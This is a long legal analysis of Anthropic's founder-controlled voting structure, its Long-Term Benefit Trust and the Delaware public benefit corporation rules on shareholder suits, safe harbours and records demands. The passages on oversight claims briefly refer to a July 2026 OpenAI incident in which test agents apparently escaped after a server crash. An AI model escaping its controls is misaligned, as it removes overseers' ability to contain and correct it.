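Outside investors are actually in a weaker position, because the founders also own Class A shares. Each founder has about 1.6% of the total vote through those shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven founders' Class A shares carry about 11.2%, which leaves roughly 38.7% for everyone else. The founders don't have to vote their own shares the same way as their joint share, but if they did, they would control about 61% of the vote.

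Low turnout widens the gap. If holders cast only four-fifths of the Class A votes, those votes would be 39.9% of the total voting power, and the founders' share would be about 56% of the votes cast.

No single founder controls the 50.1%. Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to vote it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes that four people can therefore determine the result. The members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and often appears in lists of its co-founders, is not a member.

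All seven founders hold senior posts at the company. A shareholder who asks for a vote against management's safety policy is therefore asking managers to vote against themselves, or at least against close colleagues. That makes it useful to find out what individual founders think before filing a proposal.

If no majority forms inside Founder LLC, its share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes cast, provided that enough members took part. The Class A vote therefore decides the outcome when the founders are deadlocked. Suppose 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal. Those votes contribute 29.94 percentage points (60% of 49.9%) and the founders' share contributes another 30.06 (60% of 50.1%), so the proposal passes with 60%. In The Legal 500's newsletter *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer expresses surprise that Anthropic left the tie-breaker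 to the public.

The seven founders cannot tie on a simple majority vote unless one abstains or leaves the group. They could also deadlock on a decision that needs more than a simple majority. The deadlock rule therefore gives campaigners a way to win without persuading four founders to support a proposal. If three backed it, three opposed it and one abstained, a majority of Class A votes would be enough. The founders' own holdings, about 22% of Class A, would presumably count towards that majority.

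The founders' share and Class A shares carry no vote on the directors chosen by the trust. An investor who wanted to replace the board because it was too cautious could win every seat open to shareholders, and the trust's directors would still be the majority.

### What investors agreed to

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that under this arrangement, buyers of Class A shares cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic also cautioned that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure makes an unwanted takeover harder, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports, citing CNBC.

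Other warnings bear directly on safety decisions. One is that pursuing the public benefit could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon business opportunities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes an admission that the company's decisions may conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term.

By using the words "long term", Anthropic has told its investors that a delay for the sake of caution might never pay off. This goes further than the usual defence of caution, that a delay will pay off eventually. An investor who later complained that a delay had cost money would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility.

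Those warnings give the company much less protection against a complaint that it did too little for safety. Directors keep their fiduciary duties whatever the prospectus discloses, so telling investors that safety may reduce profits does not excuse directors who neglect it. It also does not cover a false statement about how carefully Anthropic tests its models. The charter or bylaws may also restrict where, or whether, shareholders can sue, so a shareholder should check them before relying on any of these arguments.

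### When the founders' share ends

The founders' control has no fixed expiry date and lasts as long as enough of them remain eligible members of Founder LLC. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. All seven are in place today, so five would have to leave before this process could start, and the two periods would together last about a year and a half. Some other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

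Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect a minority of the directors, while the trust would continue to choose the majority. Anthropic's board would also split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Delaware shareholders can usually remove directors on such a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, so a new investor would need to win elections over several years to replace even the minority that shareholders elect.

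Staggered terms would make it harder for investors to punish a board for holding back a profitable model, but also harder to remove directors who had ignored a danger. The Standard notes that large US companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards in this century, because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its special share. Even if that share passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Anthropic says such plans preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The balancing requirement would remain, but financially disinterested trustees would no longer choose the directors who apply it.

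### Who can override the trust

In 2023 Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required grew as the trust gained seats on the board.

These provisions drew early criticism. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If the company's largest investors could abolish the trust, the trustees might avoid decisions that would provoke those investors.

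According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary and so a weak source, the charter in force before the listing provided two ways to amend the trust's powers from November 2025. One required 75% of the voting stock held by the founders, and the other required 85% of the company's total voting power.

The listing changed the balance of power between the trust, the founders and the employees. The first draft of Anthropic's filing gave special control to the trust and included no founders' share. The Legal 500 compared seven versions and found that a later draft added the founders' share. In thezvi's reading of the public filing, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees take part through Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters. Almost all of its votes depend on how many shares employees have pledged to charity,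 and the class disappears when the founders' share does.

Tying votes to charitable pledges reduces one conflict of interest, because an employee who has promised shares to charity has less to gain personally from weakening the trust to raise the share price. Employees may still be loyal to the founders or agree with them. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Under Anthropic's rules, staff in a similar movement could vote as well as threaten to resign.

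Outside investors appear to have less power than before. If the new charter kept a threshold of 85% of all voting power, investors could never reach it without the founders, because Class A has only 49.9%. The result could differ if the charter counted the classes separately. Anyone relying on the trust to resist pressure should therefore check the charter now on file in Delaware for the exact vote required, and check separately who can amend the trust's powers, who can end the trust, and whether the trustees must consent.

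### The Ben & Jerry's risk

The scholars Fried and Reiter question whether any guardian of a company's mission can override investors for long. They argue that a guardian with real power will sooner or later make a decision that costs investors money. The investors will resist, and the conflict may damage the business or end with the guardian's removal. Fried and Reiter call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk".

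The name comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods group Unilever bought in 2000. The sale agreement preserved an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to the local licensee the following year, and sales in the territories continued. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued. A federal judge refused to freeze the sale during the case, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. Unilever later separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and in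 December 2025 the new parent introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service that forced out the independent board's chair.

The independent board could speak and sue, but it could not stop its parent from selling a business or replacing a chief executive. The agreement had divided the company's affairs into mission and commercial matters, but the most serious disputes involved both. Releasing a powerful AI model is likewise both a safety decision and a commercial one, so whoever has the power to classify it may control the outcome.

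Anthropic's trust starts from a stronger position than Ben & Jerry's guardians did, because it elects most of the directors at the top of Anthropic. The guardians sat on the board of a subsidiary and had no say over Unilever's own directors. But the trust is more exposed in another way, since Anthropic's rules include a way to change or end its powers. Ben & Jerry's is also only one case, about political speech rather than physical danger, so it cannot show how often such arrangements fail.

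Fried and Reiter nevertheless consider Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026), though not because it resolves the tension between mission and money. The key difference they see is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Investors may value this provision as a lawful way to end a bitter and lasting conflict, but it is the trust's main weakness for anyone who wants the trust to block a dangerous release.

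Fortune published its account on 1 June, the day Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. The founders' share became public knowledge months later, so the argument needs updating. If founders and employees are now the people who can overrule the trust, investors have less protection than the paper assumed, and insiders pose a greater threat to the trust.

OpenAI's investors have no equivalent vote, but the Fortune article includes a prediction that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price. So a guardian can lose power through renegotiation even where nobody has a formal right to remove it.

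### Founder control and Anthropic's defence of it

Fried and Reiter worry about guardians who are too strong for investors to tolerate. Critics who care more about safety worry instead that Anthropic's trust is too weak and has the wrong expertise. thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

The backgrounds of the people involved give this criticism some support. The three trustees listed above made their careers in global health, national security, and law and international affairs. The directors associated with the trust include Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent. None of them is known mainly for AI safety research, but their experience is relevant to some safety decisions. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35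 medicines, and drug companies must regularly decide whether the evidence justifies releasing a product that could hurt people. Cuéllar helped lead an expert report for California on governing advanced AI. People with such experience can judge whether managers followed a sound process, but they may depend on those managers to explain what a model can do.

Anthropic defends founder control by saying that the seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. With a majority of the votes, they can refuse a takeover or an investor campaign that would push the company towards less cautious releases. The trust is meant to help ensure that Anthropic balances its goals responsibly, and its trustees do not profit from the balance the company chooses.

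Anthropic's founders profit when its share price rises. Each kept around 240 million shares after the listing, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but that still leaves each of them billions of dollars. Even the pledged shares may give them a reason to want a higher share price, because it means more money for the causes they support.

Their stated plans matter as much as their wealth. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company has told investors that it will lose to its rivals without this. He also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. If so, four founders who sincerely believed in the mission could still vote down a longer delay, because they think a safety-minded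 company has to stay at the front. The trust could respond only by choosing different directors, and if thezvi is right about the trust's powers, the founders and employees could then overrule it.

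## Suing a public benefit corporation over how it balanced its interests

A shareholder who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or choose OpenAI Group's directors can still sue the directors for failing to balance the interests they must weigh. Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so the same few sections of state law govern the claim. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* limits who may bring it and gives directors a strong defence. In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled on that defence for the first time and found in the directors' favour.

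### Who may sue

Only shareholders can bring this claim. Section 365 requires directors to weigh the interests of people the company materially affects, but it also states that directors owe those people no duty on account of those interests. Hugging Face, for example, could not sue OpenAI Group's directors for giving its security too little weight.

Section 367 also requires the shareholders who sue to own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) gives both figures but omits that the dollar figure applies only to listed companies. That condition affects Anthropic and OpenAI very differently.

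Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Two per cent of that is $30 billion, so the $2 million figure applies. At the offer price, plaintiffs would need about 24,100 shares, or roughly one part in 750,000 of the company. If the price doubled to $166, they would need about 12,050. A safety disaster that halved the price to $41.50 would raise the requirement to about 48,200 shares, just when shareholders had most reason to sue.

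OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so its shareholders need the full 2% to sue. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each held more than a quarter of the Group in October 2025, so either could sue alone, but an ordinary employee or small investor could not.

OpenAI's stock market listing, now put off until 2027, would cut the shareholding needed to sue from about $17 billion to $2 million. The court measures the holding on the day the suit begins, so a shareholder who objects to a decision made in 2026 could wait for the listing before suing. Delaware courts generally allow three years for claims that directors breached their duties.

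Small shareholders can also pool their shares. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 Anthropic shares each, worth $8,300 per person, could bring a case that none of them could bring alone. Pooling is much harder at OpenAI. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held about 47% of the Group after its restructuring, so those suing would need more than 4% of that combined stake. Employees would also have to be willing to sue their employer's directors.

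Section 367's ownership requirement is based on shares and does not mention votes, so on its wording the technology companies that hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares could sue too. They seem unlikely to sue over a risky launch, since many of them sell Anthropic the computing power that a successful model would use.

The ordinary rules for derivative suits also apply, including Section 327, which requires a shareholder to have owned stock at the time of the challenged decision. Open Casebook notes that this section sets no minimum holding. Together, the two sections suggest that someone who owned one Anthropic share when the board approved a launch could buy the rest before suing, though a court might interpret them more strictly. Someone who owned no shares at the time could not qualify by buying them afterwards. Campaigners who expect to contest future decisions would therefore benefit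 from buying some shares early, ideally with every member of a group doing so.

Shareholders cannot avoid the ownership threshold by presenting their complaint as a personal loss. Section 367 was headed "Derivative suits" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), but its current text covers individual suits and every other kind of action to enforce the balancing requirement. It does not cover claims that rest on other duties, so a small shareholder may be able to bring one of those instead if the facts support it, such as a claim that directors enriched themselves or failed to oversee the company. Texas, by contrast, lets many companies set a minimum holding for derivative suits in general.

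### What directors must balance

Directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the corporation affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, "or reduction of negative effects", on people, communities or interests other than shareholders as such. A board that withholds a dangerous model to avoid harm can therefore be pursuing a public benefit, even though the public receives nothing new.

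The statute does not rank these interests or specify how much of one a board may give up for another. Suppose tests suggest a small chance that a new model would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and that a three-month delay to improve its safeguards would cost $3 billion. The directors must consider the danger, the money and the charter's public benefit. They could then lawfully choose either the delay or the launch, so a plaintiff cannot win just by showing that the other choice was better.

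The plaintiff has to challenge how the directors reached their decision. Useful evidence would include minutes that recorded revenue forecasts but nothing about the test results, or signs that managers had kept the results from the board.

Another source of evidence is the benefit statement that Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders at least every two years. It must cover:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of affected people
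- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- facts about the company's results under those standards
- an assessment of how well the company met its objectives

A shareholder can compare a safety decision with these objectives. If a company told shareholders that outside experts would test every major model, and its board then approved a launch without such a test, a shareholder could argue that the directors lacked information they considered important. The missing test would not prove a breach by itself, because the board can change its objectives.

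The statement is weak evidence of whether a company is safe, because the company chooses the objectives and measurements and then judges its own performance. CNA notes that the law requires no independent audit. Greg Curtis, of Patagonia's nonprofit shareholder, told Latsonas that boards have considerable leeway in how they report to shareholders, and that the PBC form can become "greenwashing". Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the governance structure in Anthropic's filing gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

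A PBC's charter or bylaws can also require it to make the statement public, provide it more often, or commit to an outside standard or certification. If the company fails to provide a statement, a shareholder below the ownership threshold may be able to sue for one, since the threshold applies only to suits to enforce the balancing requirement.

### The safe harbour

Section 365 also gives directors a safe harbour for any decision that involves the balancing requirement. It treats a director as having met their legal duties if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

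To be informed, directors need to consider the important information reasonably available to them. Delaware courts usually find that directors failed to do this only if they were grossly negligent. A board that read a summary of the safety tests and questioned the people who ran them would probably meet the standard, even if it misunderstood part of what it heard. Directors might fail it if they approved a powerful model in ten minutes without asking about the tests.

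A director is disinterested if they have no personal stake in the decision that could distort their judgment. Owning stock in the PBC does not create a conflict by itself, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. A plaintiff therefore could not disqualify the founders on Anthropic's board just by pointing to their shares. Stronger evidence would be a more specific interest, such as owning another business that would lose a valuable contract if the model came out late.

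The third condition is very easy to meet because it excludes only what corporate lawyers call waste, a decision so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could approve it. A board will almost always have a sensible reason for a launch, which can earn money, or for a delay, which can prevent harm.

The safe harbour protects directors and does not mention executives. This could matter when a chief executive approves a launch without asking the board. But Section 365 also places the balancing duty on the board, so a plaintiff would probably have to argue that the executive breached the ordinary duties of care and loyalty.

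### The first ruling

The first Delaware decision on the duties of PBC directors concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. According to Reed Smith (2026), the company was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders, which already owned about 25% of its stock, offered $20 million in financing. *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers, explains that under the deal the company would also convert the debt it owed them into shares, and their stake would rise to nearly 85%.

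One of the two investors had chosen two of MPower's directors, so the board gave the negotiations to a special committee of independent directors, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). Current and former shareholders later sued the committee's members. They alleged that the committee had not properly checked whether other investors would offer better terms, and that the two investors had helped it breach its duties. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026) included Educational Testing Service, which runs the TOEFL English exam.

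Their case relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision about selling control of a company. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, and courts examine the sale more closely than a routine business decision. Gadinis gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above the company's estimated worth.

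Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the MPower case on 29 July 2026. He held that PBC directors have no duty to seek the highest price at the expense of everything else, because Section 365 requires them to balance price against the other two interests. That holding changed what directors had to aim for, but it did not settle how closely a court should examine their work.

Cook suggested that courts might apply "PBC enhanced scrutiny" to a sale of control. A judge would then ask whether the directors' balancing of the interests fell outside the range of reasonableness, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). The safe harbour was enough to end the case, and Cook did not decide whether this test applies, although he indicated that MPower's committee would have passed it.

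The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee's members were independent and disinterested. Their complaint about the search for other investors concerned only shareholders' money and did not challenge how the committee had considered the other interests. Cook concluded that they had not adequately alleged a failure in the committee's decision as a whole. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that he dismissed the case with prejudice, which means the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again.

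This reasoning suggests that a shareholder who challenges a safety decision by alleging only that a delay cost money would repeat the MPower plaintiffs' mistake. A complaint alleging only that a launch was dangerous might face the same objection. A stronger complaint would describe what the directors knew about the money, the people at risk and the public benefit, then identify important information they failed to consider.

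The ruling leaves several questions open. Because of the plaintiffs' concession, Cook did not have to decide when a PBC director's personal interests become a conflict. The plaintiffs also did not claim that the company had neglected its public benefit, which is what someone worried about a careless launch would usually want to argue. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court could read the statute differently.

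The balance also remains largely undefined. Cook ruled out price as the only goal but did not explain how much weight the other interests deserve. More cases may follow, as nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or plan to do so soon, according to the law firm Weil.

### A delay and a launch under the same test

Suppose Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model for six months, and a shareholder sued because the company lost billions in sales. Suppose instead that the board launched the model despite a warning from its safety staff, and a different shareholder sued.

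| Question for the court | Six-month delay | Launch despite the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the directors inform themselves? | Yes, if they reviewed the test results and the likely cost of waiting | Yes, if they heard the warning and considered the planned safeguards |
| Were they disinterested? | Probably, unless a director stood to gain from the delay in some personal way | Probably, since owning Anthropic shares is not enough to create a conflict |
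| Could a sensible person have approved the decision? | Yes, because it might prevent serious harm and costly lawsuits | Yes, because it would bring in revenue and help the company keep up with rivals |
| Likely result | The board wins | The board wins |

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus would further weaken the first shareholder's case. According to CNA, one warning is that the board might not resolve conflicts between the three interests in shareholders' favour.

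The second shareholder faces the argument that a safety-minded company has to stay at the front of the industry, which can justify almost any launch. Directors who believe this argument can say that the mission requires the revenue from a risky model. A judge would only need to accept that a sensible person could agree with this strategy, even if the judge did not.

Staff warnings can help the board in court, because directors who listen to a detailed warning and then launch have a better claim to be informed than directors who never asked. An employee's written warning will not by itself make the launch unlawful, but it is still worth making because it may change the decision or show that managers hid the problem from the board.

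The law does give one advantage to someone who thinks a board is too careless. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law act in bad faith, and they cannot defend that decision as a balancing of interests. Directors who launch a model in deliberate breach of California's SB 53 could therefore lose their protection. Delaying a model rarely breaks any law, so a shareholder who wants a faster launch will seldom have a similar argument.

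The safe harbour protects only decisions, so it would not apply if nobody told OpenAI's directors that staff had resumed testing after the server crash of July 2026. A shareholder would then need an oversight claim, which concerns how the board monitors serious risks. A case against OpenAI would also differ from an ordinary balancing claim because the company's charter tells directors to consider only the mission on safety issues.

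### What a court can order

Directors are unlikely to pay damages for getting the balance wrong. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter protect directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large Delaware companies have such a provision. Under Section 365, a PBC director without a conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith, for this purpose, by failing to satisfy the balancing requirement. A charter can reverse this rule, so a plaintiff should check the charter before seeking damages.

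The same rule applies to whether a company may cover its directors' legal costs. A director who failed to balance the interests but had no conflict of interest could therefore avoid damages and have the company pay for the defence.

A court order would usually be more valuable than damages to someone concerned about safety. The Court of Chancery can declare that directors breached their duties and issue an injunction requiring them to do something or stop doing it. For example, it might block a launch until the directors had considered a test result they had ignored. The court would be much less likely to choose between safety and revenue, since the statute gives that job to the board.

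To stop a launch before a full trial, a shareholder generally has to show a good chance of winning and a threat of harm that money could not repair. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could meet the second condition because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. But shareholders often learn about a launch on the day it happens, too late to prevent it.

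A shareholder who sues to end a delay might also find that the model is obsolete by the time a court could order the company to reconsider. The MPower plaintiffs sued in 2025 and waited until late July 2026 for a ruling, which dismissed their case before trial. OpenAI took less than two months to replace the model it had shelved.

### Leaving PBC status

A company can escape the balancing requirement for future decisions by giving up its PBC status, and Delaware has made this easier. In 2020 it removed the special votes that the statute had required for certain charter amendments and mergers. The section that replaced those rules only restricts mergers with nonprofit corporations that have no stock.

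The general rule for changing a charter now applies when a public benefit corporation gives up that status. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it, unless the charter requires a larger or separate vote. Under that rule, the founders' 50.1% of the vote at Anthropic would be enough to approve the change. They could not start the process themselves, because the board must propose it and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Outside investors who consider Anthropic too careful could not propose the change through the board or pass it without the founders.

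OpenAI Group could not remove its mission in this way without the Foundation's written approval. PBC status alone does not guarantee that either company will keep the balancing requirement, so anyone relying on that status should check the company's current charter for the exact vote needed to drop it.

### Arguments over judicial deference

Courts defer to PBC boards partly because judges have no common measure for the interests involved. A judge can compare two bids for a company by their value to shareholders, but weighing $3 billion in lost sales against a small chance of a catastrophic cyberattack requires technical forecasts and a moral judgment about risk. Directors may make that comparison badly, but a judge hearing from each side's paid experts might do no better.

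Without a safe harbour, investors could also sue directors for delaying a launch, and shareholders worried about safety could sue them for going ahead. That risk could discourage companies from becoming PBCs. Etsy, the online marketplace, said in 2017 that legal uncertainty was one reason it had not converted, according to CNA.

For people who want AI companies to be more cautious, the best argument for courts deferring to boards is that only shareholders can bring these suits, and most of them bought shares to make money. If courts reviewed every safety decision closely, cautious boards might face more lawsuits than reckless ones. The safe harbour gives a board that wants to shelve a dangerous model strong protection against lawsuits from its own investors.

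This argument assumes that shareholders lose money mainly from caution, which is not always true. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue. An investor who expects a careless AI company to face similar costs has a financial reason to want more safety, and the safe harbour would hinder that investor's suit too.

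Simmerman and colleagues, whose firm advises companies, welcome the MPower decision for giving boards "significant protection and flexibility", but Curtis worries about that flexibility. The balancing requirement may still influence directors who take it seriously, but courts will rarely correct those who do not. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

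Under the "social business judgment standard" that Gadinis proposed in Fortune, the company would still make the final choice, but it would need more than a documented process for setting safety policies. It would also have to make senior officers responsible for carrying out the policies and hold them accountable when a model crossed a capability threshold. The company would then audit its own compliance and report the results to a board committee with enough independence and expertise to act.

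Under such a standard, OpenAI would have needed a policy before July 2026 for handling unexpected agent behavior in tests. A named officer would have been responsible for applying it after the server crash, and a board committee would have received reports on whether staff complied. A court could then check whether OpenAI had followed these steps without deciding whether resuming the tests was wise.

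This would help most when nobody can tell who approved a risk or why, and less when a company carefully documents a dangerous choice. Gadinis does not say who could bring a claim under the standard. If Delaware kept its current rules on who may sue, members of the public would still depend on shareholders with enough stock to bring a claim.

Courts could adopt part of the idea without a new statute by requiring more before they accept that a PBC's directors were informed. For a model that might cause mass harm, courts could expect the board to have heard from technical experts who did not report to the managers seeking the launch. The MPower ruling doesn't require this or rule it out. Under the enhanced scrutiny Cook suggested, a judge would also ask whether the balance itself was reasonable. But he suggested it for sales of control, and a court would need a reason to extend it to product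 launches.

A company could also choose stricter accountability in its charter. The charter could treat a failure to balance the interests as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. It could require an outside assessment of the company's safety record, with the results made public. Shareholders can press for such changes, but a charter amendment would need the support of the board, whose members would face the greater risk of liability.

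## Obtaining company records and suing for failed oversight

A shareholder of any Delaware company, PBC or not, can sue its directors for failing to monitor a central risk. The $2 million or 2% threshold does not apply to this oversight claim, and the PBC safe harbour covers only decisions, so it does not protect directors who failed to make one. But the shareholder must describe in detail what the directors knew and did before a court will order the company to hand over evidence, and the company holds most of that information. Shareholders therefore usually start by demanding records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law.

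The law firm Perkins Coie notes that Delaware judges were often sceptical of complaints from shareholders who had not asked for records first, and were more likely to dismiss them. A case against the energy company Clearway followed the usual order. A lawyer for Clearway told Todd (2026), in *Litigators of the Week*, that a shareholder demanded records in 2024 and filed a derivative suit after the company produced documents.

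### Making the demand

A shareholder needs only one share to demand company records. The shareholder sends a sworn, written demand to the company's registered office in Delaware or its main place of business. Someone who holds shares through a broker must attach proof of ownership, and a lawyer acting for the shareholder must attach written authorization, according to the text of Section 220 on Counsel Stack, a legal website.

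The demand must have a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible mismanagement qualifies, but Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains that curiosity and disagreement with a board's decision do not. A shareholder who wrote that OpenAI should not have resumed its tests in July 2026 would probably fail, but could succeed by asking whether the directors had any way of learning that agents had escaped.

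A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing also needs a credible basis, which means some evidence that wrongdoing may have occurred, but not proof that it did. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court took a fairly generous view of this evidence in *Paramount Global v. Rhode Island*, where a minority shareholder had demanded records after news reports suggested that the media company's controlling shareholder had blocked a sale. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that the court accepted sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that emerged after the demand.

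The judges split 3–2. In *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* (2026), Akin expects the ruling to matter most in fast-moving, high-profile situations. News of an AI accident often comes out in stages and from unnamed sources, so a shareholder could start with press reports and strengthen the case as more facts emerge.

The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity". Magistrate Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, held that this is not a high threshold. The company only has to understand why the shareholder wants the records and what to look for. Each record must also be "specifically related" to the purpose. He read this requirement more strictly, to mean that the record must be essential to the purpose.

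The company then has five business days to reply before the shareholder can go to the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) enforced this timetable against shareholders of FloSports, a private company, and they got no records. They had tried to add a new demand to their lawsuit before the five days were up, and had signed their sworn statements two weeks before the demand.

### What Senate Bill 21 removed

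Until 2025, Section 220 gave shareholders access to "other books and records" without defining them. Courts usually limited this to formal board documents, but in *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to see some emails. Senate Bill 21, which Delaware's governor signed on 25 March 2025, replaced the open phrase with nine categories. The most useful for an inquiry into safety are:

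- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with such action
- certain contracts that give shareholders power over the company's decisions
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

Shareholders now generally cannot obtain emails, text messages and internal reports that never reached the board. A court can order the company to produce other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that the records are necessary and essential. If minutes or annual financial statements do not exist, the court can order the company to produce their functional equivalent.

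In *Moran*, Magistrate Wright used both exceptions to give a shareholder, the company's former chief executive, nearly everything he had asked for. But the company had failed to defend itself, so Wright had to accept the shareholder's factual claims as true. The exceptions would be harder to use against a company that contested the case.

The amendments took away less than it may seem. Morris James (2026), reporting on a case against the advertising technology company The Trade Desk, notes that access to informal materials such as emails was already the exception under the old law. The phrase "in connection with actions" may create a more serious gap for safety cases. If directors heard a briefing about an escaped agent and took no action, the company could argue that the briefing papers fall outside the list.

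The company can also attach conditions. It may restrict how the shareholder uses or shares the records, which might prevent a campaigner from giving them to a journalist. It may redact passages unrelated to the stated purpose. It may also require that any later complaint be treated as including all the records, so that a judge can read the passages that help the directors as well as those the shareholder quoted.

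Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), whose firm advises companies, defend the changes in *New Day, New Rules*. They argue that records demands had become drawn-out searches through emails and texts, much like the evidence-gathering stage of a full lawsuit. But the changes also make it easier for managers to hide embarrassing facts from shareholders by leaving them out of board papers. This is risky for managers, though, because minutes that never mention a central danger can become the shareholder's best evidence.

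The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the challenged parts of Senate Bill 21 on 27 February 2026, in the same Clearway case. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the bill did not unlawfully take power from the Court of Chancery by protecting certain transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. It also held that the bill could apply to claims that already existed.

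Neither question concerned company records. Micheletti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the court said the case did not involve the changes to Section 220. Those limits are in force, but the ruling did not address them.

Directors have a much stronger right to records than shareholders do. They may inspect any corporate records for a purpose reasonably related to their position, and a company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. A director chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could therefore ask for test results and staff emails that an outside investor would struggle to obtain.

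### From Caremark to Boeing

The oversight claim takes its name from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid large sums to resolve allegations that it illegally paid doctors. Shareholders accused the directors of failing to prevent the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

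In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a breach. A shareholder can show that directors completely failed to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it or the warnings ("red flags") it produced. Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job, so a weak system or a slow response is not enough.

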